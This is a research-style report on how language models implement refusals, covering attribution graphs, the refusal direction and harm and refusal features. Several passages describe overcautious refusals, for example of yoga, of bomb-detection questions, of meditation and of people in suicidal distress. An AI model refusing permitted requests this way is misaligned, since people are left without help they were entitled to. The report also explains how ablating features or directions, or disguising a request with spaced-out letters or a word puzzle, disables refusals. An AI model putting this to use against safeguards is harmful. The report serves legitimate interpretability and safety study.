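# How language models build refusals from general-purpose components

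## What a refusal circuit is and how shared parts are detected

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. It starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Further training turns the base model into an assistant, and one part of that training, safety training, teaches it to refuse harmful requests. For example, if a user asks for an article that defames someone, the model's refusal will usually open with an apology and a statement that it can't help.

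To refuse a request, an assistant has to represent what the request is about and write a fluent reply, which it also has to do when it answers normally. Only the step from "this is harmful" to "decline" is specific to refusing, and it isn't obvious how much machinery that step takes. Safety training could have built separate parts for the whole job, or it could have connected parts that already served ordinary reading and answering. The difference matters to anyone who wants to make a model refuse more or less without changing its other behavior.

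### How a transformer computes a token

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces one new token at a time. It begins by converting each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, layer $l$ performs two additions at position $i$:

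$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

The attention step moves information between positions using many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the tokens up to and including the current one, and these scores form its attention pattern. The head then copies information from those tokens to the current position in proportion to their scores. One set of weights determines the scores, and another determines what information is copied. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It has thousands of neurons, and each one takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through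 a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream.

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, which makes them awkward units of study. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains this by superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers usually address this by training a second network, called a dictionary, to re-express the model's activity as a sum of a few active units from a very large set. These units are called features, and each tends to activate for one recognisable concept, such as basketball. In this report, "component" can mean an attention head, a neuron, a whole MLP block or a feature.

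### Circuits, and how much two of them can share

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour. In a much-studied example, the model should complete "Matthew and Robert were together, and Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model family, some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name, and mover heads copy the remaining name.

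In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether this circuit did anything else. They gave GPT-2 Medium a task with different grammar and content, in which a short list of coloured objects is followed by a question about the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads (78%). Most of the mover heads that copied names also copied colours. The name task also used three inhibition heads and one "negative mover", which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and the colour task also used three heads that gather the content of the question.

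Since 25, 4 and 3 add up to 32, the 78% is a Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A Jaccard figure means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If each component lands in each of two sets independently with probability $p$, it is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The ratio is $p/(2-p)$, which Feng, Guo and Hu (2023) prove in *Average Jaccard Index of Random Graphs* is the exact expected value in the equivalent problem for random networks. Two random sets that each hold a fifth of the components ($p = 0.2$) therefore overlap at about 0.11. For GPT-2 Medium, with 28 or 29 of 384 heads in each circuit, chance is about 0.04, so 0.78 is far above it.

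Researchers sometimes subtract one set from another before comparing, for instance to remove components that matter for everything, which lowers the chance level. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), each difference set has density $p(1-p)$, which replaces $p$ in the formula. For $p = 0.2$, the chance level falls to about 0.09.

Above-chance overlap is only weak evidence of meaningful sharing, because some components are more likely than others to turn up in a circuit, and some turn up in nearly all of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits in five models for six tasks, including some as different as addition and school science questions. When they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, the circuits of different tasks overlapped at 0.56 on average under one of their two extraction methods. Disabling a task's own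 circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. With single neurons as the units, overlap fell to nearly zero for most pairs of tasks, and the difference in accuracy loss rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points. A smaller check using features in one model gave results similar to those for neurons.

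Refusal and comprehension are therefore almost guaranteed to share MLP blocks, so finding that they do tells us very little. Finding that they share a neuron or a feature is informative. The extraction method also has to stay the same across the comparison. Li and Subramani's two methods agreed at only 0.23 on the *same* task, well below the 0.56 that one method gave for different tasks.

Merullo and colleagues' further comparisons support the same conclusion. Only 22% of the circuit for picking a plausible end year for a war also belonged to the colour circuit, and only 17% belonged to the name circuit. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the top ten heads for names and the top ten for colours did not overlap. But five of the ten name heads behaved as movers or negative movers on both tasks, so a larger model may reuse a type of head without reusing the same individual heads.

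Conversely, the same head can play different roles in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which arrows exist between points A, B and C. They then asked either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether a direct arrow runs from A to C, keeping the facts and the heads under study fixed. In the smallest of their five models, the same nudge to an early head moved a later head more than twice as much under one question as under the other. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they used two simpler questions, each about a single arrow, and edited an early internal state without changing the written instruction. The same later heads then responded to a different fact. A head that takes part in both refusals and ordinary answers might likewise respond to different information in each case, which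 a list of shared heads wouldn't show.

### Attribution graphs

Much of the feature-level evidence about refusal comes from attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt and one output token, which features influenced which others and the output. The method developed by Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic builds one in four stages.

They start by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, the older kind of dictionary, learns to reproduce the model's activity at some point. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP block *does*, from input to output, a distinction that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts neatly. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ the residual stream and $a^{\ell}$ the feature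 activities at layer $\ell$, the imitation is

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU sets activity below a threshold to zero and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ stands in for the real MLP output. Training penalises both errors of imitation and dense activity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

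Next they replace the neurons with the features, which gives a replacement model. On its own, this model only roughly matches the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts (chosen to leave out easy tokens). So for each prompt under study, they add back whatever the transcoder missed at every layer and position, which makes the result match the original exactly on that prompt only. Each correction becomes an error node in the graph, representing a part of the computation that the features don't account for. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream between steps, at their values from the original model's run.

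With those quantities fixed, direct effects between features become linear, and drawing the graph is bookkeeping. The nodes are active features at particular positions, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the source's activity times a fixed connection strength, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

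The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last stage is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues add up each node's direct and indirect influence on the output along all paths, then discard the nodes and edges with little influence. Their default setting removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a 2025 application of the method to multilingual models, keeps the features that carry 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that carry 95%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, which is slow and can produce labels that reflect what they hope to find.

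These blind spots matter for refusal in particular. Error nodes have no inputs, so any chain that reaches one stops there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the tokens around option B but omits the step that identified B as correct. Work on feature interactions inside attention heads has since explained part of this step. By default, a graph also shows only active features, so it omits features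 whose suppression affected the output.

For these reasons, a graph is a hypothesis about the model, and its makers treat it as one. When they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of disabling the first, the rank correlation was 0.72. The graph is therefore accurate enough to guide experiments but not to replace them.

### Ablation, patching and steering

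Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. For example, researchers run the model on a harmful request and on a harmless one, copy a single head's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the reply changes. In steering, researchers raise or lower a feature's activity while the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs this way, typically by setting a group of features to the negative of its normal activity and checking whether downstream features drop as the graph predicts.

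Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, and patching is the closest thing to a test of whether it is sufficient. The two can give different results, as Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) show with an artificial task in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave a small model, Pythia-410M, long strings of two symbols and measured how the balance between the symbols shifted its preference between two answer words. When the strings came in one order, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, and patching that head reproduced the effect almost exactly, with a recovery score of 0.97 out of 1. With the order reversed, ablating a set of twelve heads removed 66% of the effect, and patching them gave a recovery score of 0.76.

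Ablation and patching can give different results, for reasons that also apply to refusal. Ablating a component can change an answer simply by disrupting the model, so the change doesn't show that the component carried the relevant information. Patching can change an answer even when ablation would not, because other components may compensate for the ablated one. A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched heads could produce the effect alone, since the rest of the model is still running, so "sufficient" in this literature nearly always means sufficient given the rest of the model.

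Ameisen and colleagues have a related worry that necessity can be too strict a standard. They often find several mechanisms contributing in parallel to one output, and a mechanism can be real and worth knowing about even if the model would produce the same output without it.

### The refusal direction

Experiments on refusal need a yardstick inside the model, and the most common one is the refusal direction: the difference between the model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues collected 128 instructions of each kind and recorded the residual stream at the fixed template tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the reply starts. For a given layer and position,

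$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average over one set. This yields one candidate vector per layer and position, and they kept whichever controlled refusal best with the least change elsewhere. Adding it to the residual stream made chat models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Across the 13 open chat models they tested, refusing harmful requests depended on this direction too.

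The direction gives every component a score. If a head or MLP block writes the vector $o$ to the residual stream, its direct contribution to refusal is the projection

$$c = \hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} o$$

with $\hat{r}$ the direction scaled to length one. A large positive $c$ means that the component pushes the model's state towards the harmful side.

The difference of averages captures whatever distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, which includes their subject matter and the model's recognition of danger as well as the coming refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger". A head with a high score could therefore be a harm detector that would be just as active if the model were summarising a crime novel. The projection also misses any head that acts indirectly, by feeding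 a later component that writes to the direction.

### Three tests of sharing

A component is dedicated if its only detectable function is to help produce refusals, and shared if it also contributes to ordinary comprehension or answering. To tell which it is, researchers can check whether it is active when the model isn't refusing, whether changing it harms other abilities, and whether it was already present in the base model. The results of these checks can conflict.

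Activity is the easiest sign of a shared part to measure and the easiest to over-read. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads from the name task were also active on the colour task, but their signal was spread over all the colours. Swapping in their activity from a different question improved the model's margin by 1 to 3%, so in effect the heads weren't helping with the colour task. They were able to help, though. When the researchers forced them and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. A head that is active on both refusals and recipes may likewise be contributing little to one or the other.

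A seemingly more decisive test is to disable components and measure selectivity, meaning how far the change alters refusal while leaving other abilities intact. Removing any component tends to do some harm, so harm to other abilities is evidence of sharing only if it exceeds the harm from disabling a random set of the same size and type, the control that Li and Subramani use. An absence of harm is even harder to interpret. Computation in transformers is often redundant, as *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) notes, and other components can compensate for a missing one. If disabling a component doesn't harm other abilities, it may have had no role outside refusal, or other components may have taken over that role.

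It could also mean that nobody tested for the right job. When Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction out of five large chat models, scores on general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic moved by no more than 1.5 points in either direction. On TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all five models got worse, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Had the researchers left out that benchmark, the direction would have looked cleaner than it is. (Whether the drop reflects an ordinary ability or just questions that sit close to refusal is not settled by the scores.)

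Classifying components by origin can mislead in both directions. Suppose safety training creates a feature for harmful requests in general, with no counterpart in the base model. The origin test would count it as new. But Ameisen and colleagues mention that features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku take their input from features for specific kinds of harm, and a model probably learns about poisons or fraud from ordinary text. The new feature might then be little more than a sum of old ones. Conversely, a head in the base model can become part of refusal later, if safety training changes what feeds into it. The origin test would class that head as shared because it was already in the base model, even though it may have done nothing similar there.

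### Three readings of refusal

Three broad accounts of refusal are worth keeping apart, and they predict different results.

Under the dedicated-circuitry reading, safety training built components specifically for refusing. Under the thin-gate reading, the model uses shared components both to recognise harm and to write a reply, and only a small refusal-specific link connects the two. Under the redundant reading, even that link is absent. Many shared components each make refusal slightly more likely, and removing several of them would have little effect.

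| Reading | Activity outside refusals | Damage to other abilities | Present before safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated circuitry | Little, across a sizeable set of components | Little, even when researchers disable the whole set | Mostly absent |
| Thin gate | Little at the link, plenty on either side of it | Little from changing the link, clear harm from changing what it connects | Recognition and output parts present, link absent or much weaker |
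| Redundant shared parts | Plenty everywhere | Little from any single component, growing as researchers disable more of them | Present, with altered strengths |

Some common evidence can't distinguish between these possibilities. A single intervention that switches refusal on or off and leaves everything else intact fits dedicated circuitry and a thin gate equally well. To tell which is present, researchers need to find out how many components are involved and where the refusal-specific ones get their input. If a single ablation changes nothing, including refusals, the model may have redundant components, or the ablated component may never have mattered. Researchers can distinguish these cases by disabling components in growing groups and checking whether refusal and ordinary abilities fail together.

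## How features for ordinary concepts combine into a harmful-request signal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to tell it apart from harmless requests that use the same words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their account, features for ordinary things and actions combine over several steps into features for harmful requests in general, which trigger the refusal. If that is right, many of the components involved in a refusal also help the model read ordinary text, and the components used only for refusing come late in the process.

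### From ordinary words to a refusal

The main example is the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". The model will advertise either product alone but declines to advertise the pair, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Nothing in the wording is harmful, so the model must use this fact about chemistry to refuse. It presumably uses the same fact to answer questions about household safety.

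The researchers traced the refusal back from its first token, "I", because Anthropic trained Claude to open refusals with "I apologize". This token is a convenient but imperfect proxy for the decision to refuse, since a helpful reply can also begin with "I". They then ablated key groups of the graph's features in the original model and recorded its most likely reply. Such interventions bypassed the refusal, so at least some of the traced features helped cause it.

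In the graph for a direct request to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Other features respond to the conversational format and to the user asking for something. All of these feed a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I".

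Two words can together activate a feature that neither activates alone, because a feature stays at zero until its total input passes a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a "make a bomb" feature has a threshold of 1, and that "make" and "bomb" each contribute 0.7. Either word alone falls short, but together they contribute 1.4, which activates the feature. If "make" were missing, any other input that contributed more than 0.3 could take its place.

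By the activity test, the features at the start of this chain are clearly shared. A model needs features for "bomb" to read a history of the Second World War and features for "make" to read a recipe. Features for the conversational format are also shared, and similar ones feed the "can't answer" features that lead the model to decline questions about people it doesn't recognise. The harmful-request features near the end of the chain are the candidates for dedicated components.

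Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines features this way in tasks unrelated to refusal. When it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Inferring that two cleaning products produce a toxic gas looks like the same sort of step, though it may use different components.

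The researchers used a disguised request to test how much the combined features matter. When they hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle, the model spelled out the answer piece by piece without first activating features for the whole word. It then began to comply, and refused only at the start of the next sentence. Just after it wrote the word, features for bombs and for a how-to request were both active, but the model had not yet combined them. The two most plausible harmful-request features were at only about 30% and 10% of their peak activity on the direct request. Once the model had written a phrase about making a bomb, features for that combination rose to roughly 80% of their earlier level.

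The researchers then supplied the missing step by switching on one "make a bomb" feature at the solved word, at ten times the activity it reached later in the reply. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse at once. Steering with features for bombs in general had much less effect. Across a range of strengths, it never made refusal the most likely outcome and raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. For this prompt, at least, the combination of topic and action had a causal role that the topic alone did not.

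There are reasons to be careful with this result. Ten times is far outside the feature's normal range, and the refusal appeared only when the researchers let attention patterns change in response, so part of the route runs through attention that the graph leaves out. Their way of intervening also guarantees that features in the edited layers respond as the graph predicts, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also chose to present examples that worked, and they estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

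### The wiring hypothesis

Each of these graphs describes a single prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues also looked for the same structure across many prompts. They began with global weights, which estimate how strongly each feature influences every other feature regardless of the prompt. They traced connections back from a general harmful-request feature and often found features for particular kinds of harm, which also activate outside conversations between a user and an assistant. Tracing forward from the general feature led to refusal features in deeper layers.

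They then built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

Several dozen features are a tiny fraction of the dictionary's 30 million, but a large number for a single yes-or-no classifier. The vectors they write fall into several loose groups by meaning, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than such a classifier. This is compatible with the single refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, because many features can write different vectors to the residual stream that share a component along one direction. Removing that direction would then weaken all of them at once.

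Some of the connected features respond to particular dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in computer hacking, and activate mostly on text like that in pretraining data. These feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one in conversation. A thriller about hackers should therefore activate the backdoor feature but mostly not the harmful-request features.

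The researchers also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects these to more general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal. The general features would then be dedicated to refusal but built almost entirely from features the model also uses for other tasks. Of the three readings of refusal, this is closest to the thin gate, although dozens of features is more than "thin" suggests.

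The observation about dictionaries is limited evidence because a dictionary learns features only for patterns that appear often enough in its training data, and assistants rarely decline requests in ordinary text. A dictionary trained on such text would contain few refusal features whether or not the model had them. The global weights come from the finished model, so they indicate that harm concepts now feed harmful-request features, but not that safety training created the connection. Comparisons with base models test the role of safety training more directly. The ranking over 200 prompts measures attribution rather than the effect of an intervention, so a feature that helps begin any reply with "I" could also rank highly.

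### Misleading labels and missing causes

A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described a refusal in the same model that didn't follow this pattern. The researchers present the results as informal and preliminary. The prompt again asked how to make a bomb, but with spaces between the letters of "bomb". The researchers chose it as a middle case between the direct request and the word puzzle, and expected the model to refuse it for the same reason as the direct request.

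In the graph, features for bombs connected directly to harmful-request features. The researchers found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed only weakly. They therefore predicted that the model would also refuse to explain how to *detect* a bomb when the user spelled "bomb" in the same way.

The model refused with almost the same opening sentence as before, declining to give advice about creating explosives even though the question was about detection. Interventions linked the word "creating" to the way the model finishes a refusal it has already begun. The model answers the question helpfully when the word is spelled normally, and it also answers when the word is hidden in the puzzle. Further tests of its replies confirmed that spacing out the letters made it refuse more often. A surface cue was therefore driving the refusal, regardless of the question's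 harmless purpose.

It is unclear how the cue leads to the refusal. A "bomb" feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it can't explain the refusal alone because it is more active on the normally spelled question about detection, which the model answers. Most of the other paths back from the early harmful-request features end in error nodes. Anthropic's researchers speculate that spaced-out letters resemble tricks that the model learned to refuse during training. They looked for direct evidence, such as a feature for disguised text that feeds the harmful-request features, but didn't find any.

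This complicates the wiring hypothesis without refuting it. Harmful-request features evidently respond to more than the combinations of harm concepts that researchers can see. The unseen input might be a detector for disguised text, perhaps one the model learned so that it could refuse disguised requests, or it might be ordinary harm concepts that the dictionary fails to capture when letters are split up. Researchers can't tell from the graph which it is. The difference matters because a detector learned for refusing would be a dedicated component near the start of the chain.

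The same update contains a warning about how researchers label features. They usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. For a few features in this graph, the published examples seemed to be specifically about making bombs, but those examples came from a narrow public dataset. The researchers had labelled the features using different data, and wrote their own test prompts to show how misleading the published examples were. They measured activity relative to the strongest published example:

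| Test prompt | "Bomb" feature |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombay" | 115% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 114% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 112% |
| The first line of a Python class called "Bomb" | 90% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89% |

This feature responds to the word in nearly any sense, even as part of a city's name in a username. A feature labelled as a harmful request fit its label better, but not completely. It reached 79% on "How do I make a bomb?", 68% on a question about making a chemical weapon, and 78% on a question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a notorious manual. The feature is thus about as active when a user asks what the book contains as when a user asks for instructions.

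Examples from a narrow dataset make a feature look more specialised than it is, so researchers who trust the resulting labels will tend to mistake shared components for ones dedicated to refusal. Shared components may also explain why a model declines harmless questions about dangerous subjects. If a feature for the word "bomb" feeds harmful-request features, every mention of the word pushes the model slightly towards refusing, and a second cue, such as odd spelling, may then be enough to make it refuse.

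### Which features cause refusals in open models

Outside Anthropic, researchers have mostly worked on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models with public sparse autoencoders. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built on an exploratory experiment that had worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma. That experiment measured how far the residual stream at layer 15 pointed along the refusal direction, at the last token before the reply. It then used the gradient to find which small changes at layer 5 would increase this most. If $d_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes, the feature's score is

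$$s_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_{x^{(5)}} R, \qquad R = \hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} x^{(15)}$$

A high score means that slightly more of the feature early on would push the model towards refusing.

Gemma normally answers a prompt asking for a strategy for hugging a person. High-scoring features for this prompt concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while features for greetings and farewells scored among the lowest. When the experimenters added the sexual-content feature to the prompt's tokens, at about the highest activity it reaches on other text, the model refused. Adding an infectious-disease feature to a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria produced a refusal that warned of a dangerous pathogen. A third prompt, about getting a client to pay for a service, brought up features for scams.

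Judging by their descriptions, these features are general-purpose, and adding one was enough to turn an answer into a refusal. But the model complied with all three prompts until the experimenters intervened, so the experiment shows that these features can cause a refusal but not whether they do so in practice. The experimenters also wrote the prompts by hand to be close to the border of refusal, and doubted that the method would give such readable results elsewhere.

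Yeo and colleagues tested requests that the two models do refuse. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each feature contributed to refusing, and kept the top 20 overall. They did this for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were in the top 20 for every category, and the researchers treat these as refusal features. They treat the rest, which appeared in only some categories, as harm features.

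They then set the harm features to minus three times their normal activity. This reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they did the same to random features. The probability of opening with "I" dropped by 0.71 and 0.37, compared with 0.06 and 0.04. (The random set was a hundred times larger than the harm set. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because most random features are inactive on any given prompt, and multiplying zero by minus three changes nothing.)

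This is good causal evidence for the link in Anthropic's graphs from features for particular harms to features for refusing. Another comparison supports the view that recognizing harm and refusing are separate stages. Llama's refusal features were 40% less active on rephrased requests that got past its safeguards than on plain versions of the same requests, but its harm features were only 10% less active. The gap was smaller in Gemma, where refusal features were 73% less active and harm features were 49% less active.

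The evidence that the harm features are general-purpose is weaker. Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories they appeared in, which doesn't show what else the features do. They also considered only features close to the refusal direction, so an ordinary feature for chemistry, or for the word "make", could matter a great deal and still be excluded.

Some evidence does suggest that refusals use general-purpose features. The public autoencoders learned their features from the base models, yet suppressing some of those features stopped refusals in the chat models, which one wouldn't expect from Anthropic's observation about pretraining-only dictionaries. Even some of the features at the refusal end of the chain have rather general descriptions, such as "compliance" and "approval".

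### Punctuation, code and backup features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger search in the same two models and got messier results. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they ablated growing sets of features near the refusal direction until the model complied. They then pruned each set in blocks of five, discarding blocks that made little difference to the probability of the token "I". Across all prompts, this left 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma.

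Ablating the selected features made Llama comply with 70% of the prompts and Gemma with 33%. Without ablation, Llama complied with 71 prompts and Gemma with 4. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features did not make Llama comply with any more prompts, and made Gemma comply with five more. The selected sets therefore play a causal role in refusal, but many of their features have no obvious connection with harm.

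Of the 110 features that Prakash and colleagues counted in Llama, 22 concern punctuation and 4 concern programming. These 26 features are less than a quarter of the total, although the paper says a majority of the features concern punctuation and programming. Another 14 concern harm, violence, safety or sexual themes, and 59 fit no particular group. In Gemma, a keyword search of feature descriptions at an earlier stage found 436 features concerning programming and 76 concerning harm, violence and safety.

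They suggest that the features might encode general grammatical structure, or that the descriptions might be wrong because of the dataset behind them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When three annotators used descriptions and example texts to match Llama features with kinds of harm, their judgments agreed with the features' measured activity only 13% of the time. But measured activity is also an imprecise standard, since 15 of 23 randomly chosen features that activated on any of five kinds of harm activated on all five.

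It's also possible that some of the punctuation features have no effect on refusal. The researchers tested features in blocks or as whole sets, so an irrelevant feature could survive because it shared a block with one that mattered. They kept only features that survived three random runs of the pruning, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. General-purpose features appeared in sets that cause refusals, but nobody showed that any single punctuation or programming feature has an effect.

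The feature sets as a whole do seem to be used for more than refusal. Ablating them in Llama raised its prediction error on ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas ablating the refusal direction left it at 2.46. In Gemma the rise was much smaller, from 3.40 to 3.55. These figures would be more informative alongside the increase in error from ablating random features.

Of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts used to select them. When the researchers left these inactive features out of the ablation, compliance fell to 43% of prompts in Llama and 12% in Gemma. Ablating an inactive feature can matter only if it would otherwise become active, so ablating other features must activate it. Prakash and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, in which backup features take over when the usual ones are missing. That would favour the view that refusal is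 spread across many parts.

These features may not be backups for recognising harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special formatting tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so activity on the opening marker can't depend on the user's request. Yeo and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, excluded the marker from their analysis partly for this reason. Activity there may just reflect disruption caused by the ablation.

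Prakash and colleagues tried switching on the backups at this marker while asking harmless questions. Gemma refused to answer some of the questions, once claiming that meditation is illegal, but stronger settings often made its sentences incoherent. Llama produced garbled text with the word "no" scattered through it.

A follow-up search found several hundred more features in Llama, 51 of them about law and regulation. Ablating only the new features made the model comply with 330 of 372 prompts. This is evidence against redundancy, because the original features did not keep the model refusing when the new ones were removed. Ablating the new features also switched off 12% of the original ones on average and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%, which suggests that the original features depend on the new ones. In Gemma, the same test made the model comply in only 3% of cases and barely affected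 the original features.

### Refusals of people in distress

The question about detecting a bomb shows how a model can refuse someone who means no harm. Such a refusal is more serious when the person is disclosing suicidal thoughts. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse these people through the same mechanism they use to refuse dangerous requests. They computed refusal directions from standard harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm, then ablated those directions while models responded to social-media posts about these subjects.

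In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused most often, Goel and colleagues ablated a direction learned from requests for dangerous help. They used sets of posts in which they had deliberately overrepresented refusals. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals fell from 20–31% of responses, depending on the dataset, to under 1%. Results for Llama were similar, and ablating random directions changed little. The direction therefore also controls refusals of people asking for support, but Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the models interpret the disclosures as harmful requests.

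The ablation also made the models less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm. On posts from Reddit, the share of replies that mentioned it fell from 50% to 38% in Phi-4-mini and from 74% to 53% in Llama. The direction may carry some recognition of danger as well as refusal, or these models may simply tend to mention the risk when they refuse.

For a view of the concepts involved, Goel and colleagues built attribution graphs for 20 responses from three small open models. They explained up to ten distinctive words in each response and used a language model to label the features and merge them into shared concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, concepts of distress fed a hub of hedging and negation. In Llama-3.2-1B, suicide-related cues passed through concepts of depression into apology and the formatting of forum posts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts of suicide risk activated concepts of crisis resources,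 but a separate structure for supportive letters shaped the reply. (The Qwen graphs actually trace a related model, Qwen3-1.7B, because Qwen2.5-1.5B had no public transcoders.)

Hedging, apology and letter-writing are clearly general-purpose, but here they appeared only in the graphs, and Goel and colleagues call the graphs descriptive and don't claim they show causal mechanisms. They also chose the 20 responses because each overlooked the person's distress, whether or not the model had refused. The graphs may therefore reveal more about how small models write inattentive replies than about how they refuse. They also don't test whether Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku holds in larger and newer models.

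## Attention heads that influence refusal and what else they do

When a request mentions a bomb, some attention head has to carry the signal from the features that respond to it to the position where the reply begins. Attribution graphs don't show why a head does this, so researchers have patched and ablated heads directly. They usually call the heads that affect refusal "refusal heads" or "safety heads". The same searches could also find general heads that carry whatever content the reply depends on, so a head with one of these names may not be specialized for refusal.

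### Six heads that can cause a refusal

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso searched for such heads in *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), before their work on the refusal direction. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta with 1,024 attention heads. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", so that only the object changed, for example from a pie to a bomb. Their measure of refusal was the difference between two logits at the last token of the prompt:

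$$s = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Sorry}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Sure})$$

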